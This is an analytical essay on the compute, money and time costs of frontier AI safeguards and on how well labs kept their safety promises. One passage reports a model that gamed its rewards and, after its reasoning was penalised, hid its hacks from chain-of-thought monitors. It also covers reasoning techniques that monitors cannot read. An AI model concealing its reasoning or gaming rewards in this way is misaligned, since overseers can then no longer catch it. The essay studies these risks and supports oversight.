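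This is good evidence for Karnofsky's view that labs can reduce the burden of safeguards enough for others to adopt them, but it covers a fairly narrow set of subjects. Few customers need help with nerve agents, so a filter can block those requests and hardly anyone will notice. Requests about cyberattacks are probably harder to filter, because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. A filter that needs little computing power can also delay a product until the filter works well enough, as happened when Anthropic paused releases in 2026 until its classifiers improved.

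### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Filters screen for dangerous requests and answers. To catch a model that cheats or deceives, a lab can use a second model, called a monitor, to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that this worked much better in almost every test than monitoring only the model's actions and answers. But the lab may have to accept lower performance or use more compute to keep the reasoning useful to the monitor, a tradeoff OpenAI calls the monitorability tax.

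The tax arises because a larger model can do more of its reasoning in the internal calculations behind each word, which a monitor that reads text can't see. A smaller model has to write out more steps to solve the same problem. OpenAI trained a series of models, the largest with about 100 times the pre-training compute of the smallest, and tested each at several levels of reasoning effort. A smaller model at high effort could often do about as well as a larger one at low effort, and was easier to monitor.

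The smaller model used more compute because it wrote much more text. If the lab put the same extra compute into the large model, it would get slightly better answers but less readable reasoning. So the lab can give up either some compute or some performance in exchange for more readable reasoning.

Suppose a large model solves a problem in 1,000 words of reasoning, using 10 units of compute. A smaller model uses 2 units per 1,000 words but needs 8,000 words. It uses 16 units instead of 10, so the monitorability tax is 60%. These numbers are invented, and the real tax would depend on the models and the task.

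The smaller model may also take longer to finish, and OpenAI left that time out of the comparison. A customer might not mind waiting a few more seconds for an answer, but if the model is doing research and each experiment depends on the last, the extra time could delay the work. The results are also fairly uncertain, because OpenAI trained each size of model only once and one of the medium-sized models didn't fit the trend.

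Labs can also get readable reasoning in ways that take less computing power. OpenAI asked a model follow-up questions about what it had just done, such as whether it had used a hint, and gave the monitor the reasoning behind the replies. The monitor then detected more. A lab could ask these questions only in suspicious cases, so it wouldn't need extra reasoning on every task.

A lab can't assume that more capable models will be easier to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak link between capability and monitorability in small open models, and the direction of the link varied with the model and the subject. Training on instruction-following made one of these models much easier to monitor but considerably worse at its tasks. OpenAI found that two of its large reinforcement learning runs had not made its models' reasoning much less readable, though it warned that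 longer runs might.

Labs can make a model's written reasoning less readable by trying to improve its behaviour, for example by penalising the model for writing that it plans to cheat. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) also affected the model's written reasoning.

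Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results showing that terms related to hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, the number it did not mention roughly quadrupled. In a similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

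Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The policy needs no extra compute, and Google probably gives up little by following it, since the penalty made the cheating harder to see without stopping it. But one small run can't show that every kind of training on reasoning is harmful. Google DeepMind's alignment researchers say in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that they have developed a framework for working out when a lab can do such training safely.

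The monitorability tax could become much larger if labs find better ways for models to think without words. In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called "recurrent depth", which lets it work partly outside the usual step-by-step reasoning. The technique alarmed safety experts, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). If such a technique makes models much more capable, a lab that avoids it to keep reasoning readable will fall behind in both research and products, which would be a far greater loss than a few per cent of compute.

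### What the overheads mean for a whole lab

Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and uses 60 to serve customers and 40 for research and training. A filter that adds 23.7% to the compute needed to serve customers would require another 14.2 units, while one that adds 1% would require another 0.6. The lab can buy the extra compute, take it from research and training, or serve fewer customers.

| How the lab finds the compute | Old filter (23.7%) | New filter (1%) |
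|---|---|---|
| Buys more | Total rises to 114.2 units | Total rises to 100.6 units |
| Serves fewer customers | 19% less use | 1% less use |
| Takes it from research | 36% less for research | 1.5% less for research |

If the lab took the filter's compute from research, and research slowed in proportion, 90 days of work would take about 140 days with the old filter and 91 with the new one. So the old filter could have seriously delayed capability research at a lab that had no spare chips and would not turn customers away. In practice, a lab would probably buy chips, raise prices or guard only its most dangerous models, and with the new filter the choice would make little difference.

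Monitoring the lab's own AI agents affects research more directly. If agents use half of the research compute and monitors add 10% to that, as in the earlier monitoring example, research loses 5% of its compute. Work that took 90 days then takes almost 95, a longer delay than the new customer filter causes. The burden could grow as agents do more of the research, or if labs use larger monitors that reason for longer, which OpenAI found generally catch more. But a lab could limit the extra compute the way Anthropic did with its filter, by running a simple check on everything and a better monitor on the suspicious cases. Proposals to reserve a fixed share of compute for safety would take far more from research than agent monitoring or the customer filter.

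The largest measured savings so far are in serving customers, and they came from engineering that other labs can copy. The experiments provide much less evidence about research delays because they compare existing models and safeguards. They don't measure the weeks a lab spends building a filter, testing a new model or waiting for someone to decide whether it is safe enough. A lab with plenty of chips could easily handle a 1% computing overhead and still have to wait a month for people to finish that work.

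## What compliance and testing cost in money, staff and time

Labs don't publish budgets for their voluntary safeguards. The best available figures are estimates of what labs would spend to comply with laws that require similar work, such as testing, documentation and incident reports. These estimates cover only the work a law would add to what labs already do, and none includes the cost of delaying a model's release.

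### Estimates for frontier labs

The most detailed estimate is in *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which the advocacy group The Future Society wrote while European negotiators were settling the terms of the EU's AI Act. It estimates the cost of complying with Article 28b, the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models, because that was the most demanding text under negotiation. The final Act and its Code of Practice differ from the draft, so the figures are only indirect evidence of the cost of complying with current EU law.

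The group assumed that a lab would employ five extra people in San Francisco for at least three months to evaluate each model, at salaries of €200,000 to €425,000 a year. It assumed that internal testing takes a third longer for each tenfold increase in the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The lab would also pay for an outside evaluation, a second one after failing the first, documentation and a quality management system. The group relied on public data, interviews with people at AI companies and evaluation organisations, and compliance costs in industries such as medical devices.

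| Training compute (operations) | Extra internal testing | Total compliance cost | Share of investment in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 3 months | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | 4.2 months | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10²⁶ | 5.3 months | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The percentages are tiny partly because the group compared compliance costs with a very large investment. For the largest model, it counted about €2 billion, nearly all of it for chips and other hardware that a lab could reuse for later models. *SB 53 FAQs*, a guide to the California bill, cites experts who put the cost of a single training run at that law's size threshold, also 10²⁶ operations, in the high tens of millions of dollars. Measured against €80 million, the same compliance cost would be about 1.8%, which is 25 times the published share but still a small expense.

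The Future Society wanted stricter rules, so it had a reason to find that compliance would be cheap. It also based its €360,000 estimate for documentation and quality management on figures for much simpler products, which may make the estimate too low. But it used the highest salary it could find for a researcher who attacks models to test them, which raises its estimate of staff costs.

The largest burden may be the time testing takes, which the group counted only as salaries. For a model the size of GPT-4, five people working for 4.2 months would cost about €500,000. If the lab held the model back until they finished, customers would get it about four months late. The group called the costs "negligible", which is reasonable for the money but leaves out the delay.

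The EU's Code of Practice, which labs can follow to comply with the AI Act, doesn't estimate how much money, staff or time compliance takes. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, the Code says only that assessing and reducing the most serious risks "merits significant investment of time and resources". Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, judged the most intensive duties in an earlier draft mostly feasible for big companies (*Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*), though a feasible duty could still take months.

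There seems to be no good published estimate of what developers pay to comply with California's SB 53. A fiscal analysis for the California Legislature covers the state's own costs, such as enforcing the bill's whistleblower protections.

New York's RAISE Act also covers frontier developers. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several leading chatbots to read the June 2025 version of the bill and estimate how many hours of work it would require. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At the highest salary in the European estimate, 2,810 hours would cost about €600,000. SB 53 probably takes less work than that version of the RAISE Act, which required regular outside audits.

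Rinehart took the wide range of answers as a sign of how unpredictable the law could be in practice, but chatbots' estimates may differ for reasons unrelated to the law, and they are made with little information about how much of the work each lab already does. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* used the same method on a proposed federal rule that would have required AI developers to report to the government. Officials expected 333 hours of work. Claude estimated 1,140 hours for the first year, Grok 380 and ChatGPT 280. The article concluded that official sources systematically underestimate such costs, but for this rule ChatGPT's estimate was below the official figure and Grok's was only slightly above it.

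Some much-quoted estimates of the cost of complying with the AI Act are for companies other than frontier labs. In 2024, Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated that compliance for a "high-risk" system would cost roughly $600,000 at first and $100,000 a year afterwards. That category covers uses such as screening job applicants, and many of the firms that sell such products are small. The initial cost could stop one of them from launching a product, but it would be negligible for a frontier lab.

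### How the bill compares with a lab's finances

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares, describes a frontier lab's finances in unusual detail. Williams's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) reported that quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion at the start of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter, when the company made its first operating profit. Press reports put third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion.

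That is about $180 million a day, and a company of this size can certainly afford testers and lawyers. Anthropic would earn enough to pay the largest compliance bill in the European estimate, €1.41 million, in less than 15 minutes. Even if the estimate were a hundred times too low, the bill for each model would be less than a day's revenue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. The company had also promised to spend roughly $800 billion on compute.

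No frontier lab appears to publish its total spending on safety. Any figure would depend heavily on what the lab counted, because much safety work also improves the product. For example, training a model not to lie about finishing a task makes it safer and also pleases customers.

The number of people involved gives a better idea of the burden. When Amodei announced in November that Anthropic was postponing its next pre-training run, he said the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that they came from teams that advance capabilities. At €425,000 each, 100 employees cost about €42 million a year, which is less than a day's revenue. But Anthropic can't easily hire another 100 people who know how to train a frontier model, so its capability research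 probably slows until the reassigned employees return or it finds replacements. By comparison, the chatbots' highest estimate for the RAISE Act was fewer than two full-time employees.

Lost sales can also be much larger than the cost of compliance. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10%, each day of delay in releasing it would cost about $18 million in sales at third-quarter revenue levels, and a 30-day delay about $550 million. The lost profit would be smaller, since serving customers uses a lot of compute, but it could still far exceed the testers' salaries. A lab worried about money should therefore be willing to spend heavily on extra testers if that would shorten testing by even a day or two.

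Anthropic told investors that it had delayed the start of pre-training for a new base model by over a month to better protect its model weights from theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). This may be the same delay that Amodei announced at the end of November. A month's work by security engineers costs very little by Anthropic's standards, but it held up the next model.

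The company also warned in the prospectus that safety measures might slow its capability gains relative to competitors and affect its revenue growth. On its own, this warning is weak evidence, because companies selling shares list almost every possible risk so that investors can't later claim they weren't told. The month's delay is much stronger evidence because it had already happened.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible and played down both the danger and its willingness to pay "real costs for safety". A promise to sacrifice profits might indeed put investors off. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This gives them more legal room than most boards have to accept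 a costly delay.

### Why companies resist rules they say they already follow

Frontier labs' objections to safety laws need explaining if compliance costs them so little. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. That summer, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made some similar precautions compulsory. Anthropic also opposed it (Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). After amendments, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it.

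A year later, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, partly because it already did most of what the bill required. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* compares the two bills.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| When the main duties apply | Before training starts | When the lab deploys the model |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required before training | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year | Not required |
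| Time to report a safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of compute cost, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

Part of the explanation is that SB 1047 required more than the companies had promised. It required labs to have safety protocols and security measures in place before they began training, so any delay in preparing these would delay the model. Safeguards that a company chooses to adopt can also cause delays. Anthropic later spent more than a month improving protection for its model weights, time it would otherwise have spent on pre-training. A lab that prepared early could avoid some of the delay, but it would have to know well in advance what security the next model needed.

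The penalties were also much larger. If a lab spent $500 million on the compute to train a model, SB 1047 could have fined it up to $50 million for a first violation and up to $150 million for a later one. A 2% chance of the first fine would add $1 million to the lab's expected costs, about as much as the total cost of European compliance for a model like GPT-4. A lab that intended to obey the law might still worry about the fine if it couldn't be sure what a court would consider adequate.

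Rinehart found this kind of uncertainty in the RAISE Act. The bill required independent audits, but it also barred labs from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. He asked why a developer whose model had passed the audit should still have to meet a separate reasonableness standard. A defender of the bill could answer that auditors make mistakes and that a lab may know about dangers they missed. But a lab that can't tell in advance whether it has done enough may spend more on lawyers, or wait longer to release a model, than the required tests alone would require.

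Liability for a very large accident could matter more than fines. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a catastrophe caused by AI might exceed what any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A company can't pay a predictable price to remove that risk. This explains why labs resist laws that make it easier to sue them, but it is not a good reason for society to make victims bear the loss.

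Openness can also put a lab at a disadvantage. Anthropic told investors that regulators had used its disclosures as a basis for closer scrutiny and could impose stricter requirements on it than on "less transparent competitors". A lab that looks harder for problems and publishes what it finds may therefore have more trouble with regulators than one that doesn't look. A law requiring every lab to publish the same information would reduce that disadvantage, which gives a relatively open lab a reason to support it.

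Companies also lose flexibility when a promise becomes law. A lab can replace an outdated test in its own framework in a day, while legislators may need a year to change a statute. Methods change quickly in this field. Rinehart argues that labs used to rely on training alone but have already added external filters and live monitoring, which puts them ahead of the rules. But the same flexibility lets a lab drop a good test because it is inconvenient. Legislators can preserve some of this flexibility by requiring a result, such as a competent test for biological dangers, and leaving the method to the lab.

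The less charitable explanation is that promises cost less because companies can break them. A lab gets public credit as soon as it makes a promise, and it can decide later whether to bear the expense of keeping it. On this view, companies dislike laws mainly because someone can enforce them.

New York's experience partly supports this explanation. The RAISE Act's drafters left out parts of SB 1047 that critics had attacked, including the shutdown requirement and the liability of companies that further train a frontier model, according to the National Law Review. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, said most AI companies would have to change little, and that the aim was to remove a company's economic incentive to "cut corners or abandon its safety plan". Critics still called the bill burdensome. In 2026, lawmakers brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine from $10 million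 to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

Lower fines save no money for a company that is certain to comply. They help a company that fears breaking the law by accident and one that wants the option of breaking it on purpose, and outsiders cannot easily tell the two apart. A company that feared only accidents should be happy with large fines for deliberate violations if the law also protected honest mistakes, so legislators could learn a good deal about labs' motives by offering them those terms.

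Compliance would cost more if laws differed from place to place, since a lab might have to write several reports about the same model. The 2026 changes to the RAISE Act reduced that duplication. For a lab this rich, the extra paperwork is mostly a reason to make the laws consistent. It doesn't explain why a company would oppose SB 1047, which would have been the only such law in the country.

### From six months to a few days

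Among voluntary safeguards, testing has most obviously got faster. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to evaluate new models. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the work, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* identified one of the models as o3, an early reasoning model.

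Some testers had less than a week. One told the newspaper that OpenAI should be more cautious as models improved and called the change "reckless". City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* also reported the remark. Some OpenAI researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for dangers such as help with biological weapons. People involved blamed competition with Google, Meta and xAI.

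OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told the newspaper that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The comparison with GPT-4 exaggerates the fall in testing time. During those six months, OpenAI repeatedly tested the model and trained it to behave better, so the period included much of the work of making it safer. The "days" of 2025 are the time that particular testers had for their evaluations. OpenAI also had to invent many of its tests for GPT-4 and could reuse them on later models.

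Automation could account for some of the rest of the fall from 180 days to 7. A computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, and another model can mark the answers. But if only a tenth of the original work had to happen at human speed and could not be done in parallel, testing would still take at least 18 days. People need time to think of new attacks, try them and follow up surprising results. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

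People involved told the newspaper that the tests had become less thorough and that they had fewer resources, which suggests that OpenAI had cut some of the work as well as speeding it up. Automation alone should have let testers do the same work in less time. The complaints don't show how much of the work OpenAI had cut, since people unhappy with the change are the most likely to talk to a reporter.

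No comparable figure seems to be public for the leading models of 2026. Labs describe their tests at length in the reports they publish with each model, but they seldom say how many days testers had with the final version before its release. Labs could easily disclose this, and it would help outsiders judge whether a lab was rushing. Even a report of several hundred pages can contain many automated results that nobody had much time to think about.

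A lab can also save time by testing unfinished versions while training continues. Most of the testing then doesn't delay the release, and it may reveal a problem while it is still easy to fix. But a model can change considerably in the last weeks of training, so the lab has to repeat the most important tests on the finished version. If that version fails, the release will still be delayed.

Even a five-day test could be a burden if important new models arrived every couple of weeks, as Carroll expects. If further work had to wait for the test, it would take up more than a third of the time between models. The lab would then feel strong pressure to shorten the test again, even though it was already far shorter than GPT-4's.

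### What outside evaluators can do in the time

Outside evaluators depend on the lab for both time and access. METR tested a version of o3 before its release in April 2025 and wrote that it had done so in a relatively short time, using only simple software to let the model act as an agent. It expected that more effort would have improved the model's performance. A rushed test shows only the minimum a model can do, so if o3 had failed a dangerous task, METR couldn't have been sure that a criminal with three months to work on it would fail too.

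Access affects the result as much as time does. An evaluator who can only type questions and read answers can't tell whether the model has noticed the test. Being able to read the model's reasoning as well gives the evaluator a better chance, and a helpful-only version makes it possible to measure what the model knows without having to get around its refusals. Providing this access need not cost the lab much money, but it means showing outsiders secrets that a competitor would want.

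Fees for outside evaluation are small relative to a leading AI company's revenue. The Future Society put the cost at between €101,000 and €410,000 per model, but warned that non-profit groups and academics did most of this work and that their costs were a poor guide to market prices. At the higher figure, Anthropic could pay for ten evaluations with about 40 minutes of revenue. Finding ten qualified teams would be harder, because AI companies hire many of the people who can do the work.

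More money could help train more evaluators, but probably not in time for the next model. A lab can immediately give existing evaluators more time by granting them access earlier. Evaluators embedded in the lab could study a model during training and have most of their questions ready when it is finished. A four-week examination might then delay release by only one week, provided the lab didn't treat the head start as a reason to shorten the examination.

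## Which promises labs kept when keeping them had a cost

Labs have made public promises about safety since 2023, so the record is now long enough to check whether they keep the burdensome ones. If safeguards are a small burden, labs should keep most of their promises and break the rest more or less at random. If the burden is large, the broken promises should mostly be those that require scarce chips, delay a model or help a rival.

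Labs' records of keeping promises can make them look more or less committed to safeguards than they are. Labs sometimes break easy promises because nobody was responsible for them, and sometimes drop a rule because it turned out to be a bad one. As Kak pointed out, they can also leave demanding measures out of their promises.

### Scoring the White House commitments

The most systematic check covers the commitments that companies began making to the White House in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company limits access to its model weights to the staff who need it. They gave each of the 16 signatories a point for every indicator satisfied by documents it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed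 on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies building the most advanced models, averaged 74%, and the other ten averaged 41%.

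The companies under the most competitive pressure did best. They also had large safety teams, and the commitments suited their businesses better than those of companies like Adobe or Salesforce. The first seven signatories scored 69% on average, and the eight that joined two months later scored 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices were closer to what the White House asked for. If so, their higher scores partly reflect promises to do what they were already doing.

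Some individual indicators give a better idea of what companies found easy.

| What the company promised to do | Companies with public evidence of it (out of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Report what its models should not be used for | 15 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public safety information with the government | 2 |
| Test for every kind of risk the White House listed | 2 |
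| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

The top of the table fits the idea that companies keep promises that take little effort. A company that describes what its model can do is also advertising it. Testing for every listed risk takes far more work, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had done it.

But cost can't explain the bottom row, because any of these companies could easily pay for some public education. It also doesn't explain why eight of the 16 scored zero on bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws and are cheap for a large technology company. Vague wording may be part of the reason, since a promise to help citizens understand AI could mean almost anything. Companies may also have cared less about some promises than others.

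Companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights, the lowest average among the eight commitments. Eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks. Protecting weights is among the more demanding promises, and it later delayed Anthropic's pre-training by more than a month. Still, some of the eleven hardly develop models of their own, and Meta had less reason to guard weights it was giving away.

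### Disclosure and conduct

A company can score low and still have kept its promises, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company that protects its weights well but says nothing about it scores zero, and it may have good reasons not to explain how it protects them. The low scores for bug bounties are stronger evidence of a broken promise, because a company can't attract reports from outsiders with a reward it keeps secret.

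A high score can also overstate how well a company kept its promises, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when the company's other actions worked against the same goal. Meta, for instance, got a point for protecting children because it partnered with the child-safety group Thorn, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some sexual exploitation of children. OpenAI got a point for advancing safety research, based on evidence up to the end of 2024, even though it disbanded its best-known team for long-term safety research that year.

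The scores also don't show whether the promises changed anything. A company that would have tested its models anyway gets the same points as one that started testing because of the White House. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did to meet it and what they would have done without it.

### Seoul and the AI Safety Index

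The Seoul commitments were easier to check, because the signatories had promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio particularly welcomed their promise to halt models that posed extreme risks, but said governments would have to back it with regulation, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

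The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, checked the frameworks after the deadline. Most signatories, including Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral, had failed to meet at least one part of the promise, according to *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), a press release in Journal of Cyber Policy. This standard is strict, since a good framework with one part missing would also fail. Meta and xAI had both published something by then.

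Writing a framework doesn't delay any model, so a company that publishes a poor one, or none, probably doesn't care much about having one. It might also worry that critics would hold it to what it wrote.

A newer comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey of the companies. The institute organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments, so it is not neutral about how fast AI should advance. In the table, "existential safety" means plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity's survival.

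| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Overall | C+ | C | C | D+ |

In the summary of the Future of Life Institute's grades, the three leading labs did best at sharing information, which rarely delays a model, and worst at existential safety, which might require them to stop development. But researchers also know least about what works in existential safety, so a lab could spend heavily on it and still get a D. The grades also measure how safe the experts think a company is, not whether it keeps its promises.

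The index's findings about particular promises are more useful. The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that this was happening before governments had put anything durable in place of the pledges. Pausing is probably the most burdensome thing a lab can promise, so we would expect these retreats if labs drop promises because they are burdensome.

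The same four companies also gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. Such a ban turns away paying customers but doesn't slow development.

### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much more capable than people. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Few labs have made such a large numerical commitment.

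*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work who said it never got close to that share. OpenAI set the team's quarterly compute budgets far below the promised level and routinely refused its requests for more chips between budgets. The company disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that month and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". In April 2026, *The New Yorker* put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew.

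Exactly how much compute OpenAI owed the team is unclear, because nobody told its members how to calculate the 20%. One of them thought it could mean 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. In the earlier example of a lab that uses 40 of its 100 units of compute for research and training, a promise of 20 units would take half of that compute, and a promise of 5 units would take an eighth.

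The pledge also covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total then grew fivefold, the promised 20% would be only 4% of the new total. OpenAI could have kept its promise with a fairly small share of its compute by waiting until it had more chips. The reported 1% to 2% is consistent with a plan to wait, but OpenAI closed the team before anyone could find out whether that was the plan.

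The company didn't answer Kahn's questions. It later said it was upholding the commitment, which it described as covering safety work across the whole company. That reading is generous, because the company made the promise while introducing one team with one purpose. It also makes the promise much easier to keep, since a lab can count filters and other work its products need anyway.

Competition for chips is a good explanation for the team's shortage, because every chip it used was one that OpenAI couldn't use for products or for training new models. But the team's standing inside the company seems to have mattered too. Five of the sources said its problems got worse after November 2023, when its other leader, Ilya Sutskever, voted to fire Altman and Altman then returned. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. If both accounts are right, OpenAI was reluctant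 to give the team chips from the beginning, and the team then lost the only person with enough influence to get them.

### Safety reports that came late

The White House signatories also promised to publish a report on every significant new model, covering its limitations and safety test results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card, a short report of this kind, about three weeks later. Google said it had tested the model before release and that the release was experimental. In August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments.

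Both commitments are worded more vaguely than the accusation implies. Neither sets a deadline for reporting on a particular model, so Google could say that a late report still kept its promise. But a safety report is most useful before people start relying on the model, and anyone with a Google account could soon use this "experimental" one.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying the model was not a frontier one. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its model card about six weeks later.

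A model card slows a lab very little unless the lab holds back a finished model until the card is ready. These delays in publishing cards therefore look like the result of the same haste that led OpenAI to shorten its testing. Some of the tests may also have been unfinished when the models came out, which would be more serious.

Under SB 53, a lab that publishes its reports late may now be breaking California law, so whether it publishes on time no longer shows much about its willingness to keep voluntary promises.

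### Anthropic's stricter safeguards

Anthropic kept a fairly expensive promise in May 2025. Its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required stricter safeguards once a model had certain dangerous abilities. These safeguards, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), included tighter security for model weights and the filters described earlier, which Anthropic had not yet made cheaper to run.

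Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 although it wasn't sure that the model had reached the threshold for them. Anthropic (2026) later wrote that it had done this by itself at "reasonable costs" and that the policy had led it to develop better filters. This is good evidence that a voluntary promise can lead a lab to accept costs, at least when they are moderate.

But just over a week before it released the model, Anthropic had made the security standard easier to meet. The standard had never required protection against highly sophisticated employees working for a hostile state. On 14 May, Anthropic extended that exemption to all employees working for a hostile state and to sophisticated insiders acting alone, so it no longer had to show that it could stop them from stealing the model.

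Anthropic gives its reasons in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The main danger at this level was that large numbers of people would get help with biological weapons from an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this was more likely to result from somebody finding a general way around the filters than from somebody stealing the weights. It added that too few employees could steal the weights to affect the risk much.

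The argument is reasonable but incomplete. One thief who published the weights would give everyone an unguarded model, and nobody could take it back. Anthropic would have to show that such a theft was very unlikely, and showing that few employees could commit it is only part of that.

The timing looks bad but doesn't settle the matter. Anthropic may have changed the requirement to avoid the expense, or because the approaching deadline made it examine the requirement closely for the first time. It could have removed much of the doubt by publishing what it would have cost to meet the old standard, or by asking an outside expert to review the change first. Wang and colleagues found evidence of an insider-threat programme only at Anthropic, so its rivals hadn't shown they could meet the old standard either.

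Smaller changes to the policy raise the same difficulty. When Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under the policy, it listed several minor lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days past a three-month deadline, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic said the delay had improved the tests, and it extended the interval to six months so that its staff wouldn't have to rush. This explanation is quite plausible, and the company deserves credit for publishing lapses that nobody else would have noticed. But as models began to improve faster, they could also change more in the six months between tests.

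### The promise to pause

In its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company still committed "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

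Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks every frontier lab should do. Anthropic still promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, whatever its rivals do. For more dangerous models, it recommends much higher standards for every lab but says it cannot commit to meeting them alone.

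For AI that can dramatically speed up AI research, Anthropic's own plan could delay a model less than the industry-wide standard would. The plan includes research on better security, detailed logs of Anthropic's development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and published risk reports. These use money, staff and compute, but a lab can do most of them while it builds the next model. The industry-wide standard would require a strong argument that even a leading state couldn't use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, and a lab that couldn't yet make that argument would have to wait.

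Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed the quick tests for biological knowledge, but more thorough studies gave unclear results, and one laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to implement some of the later safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

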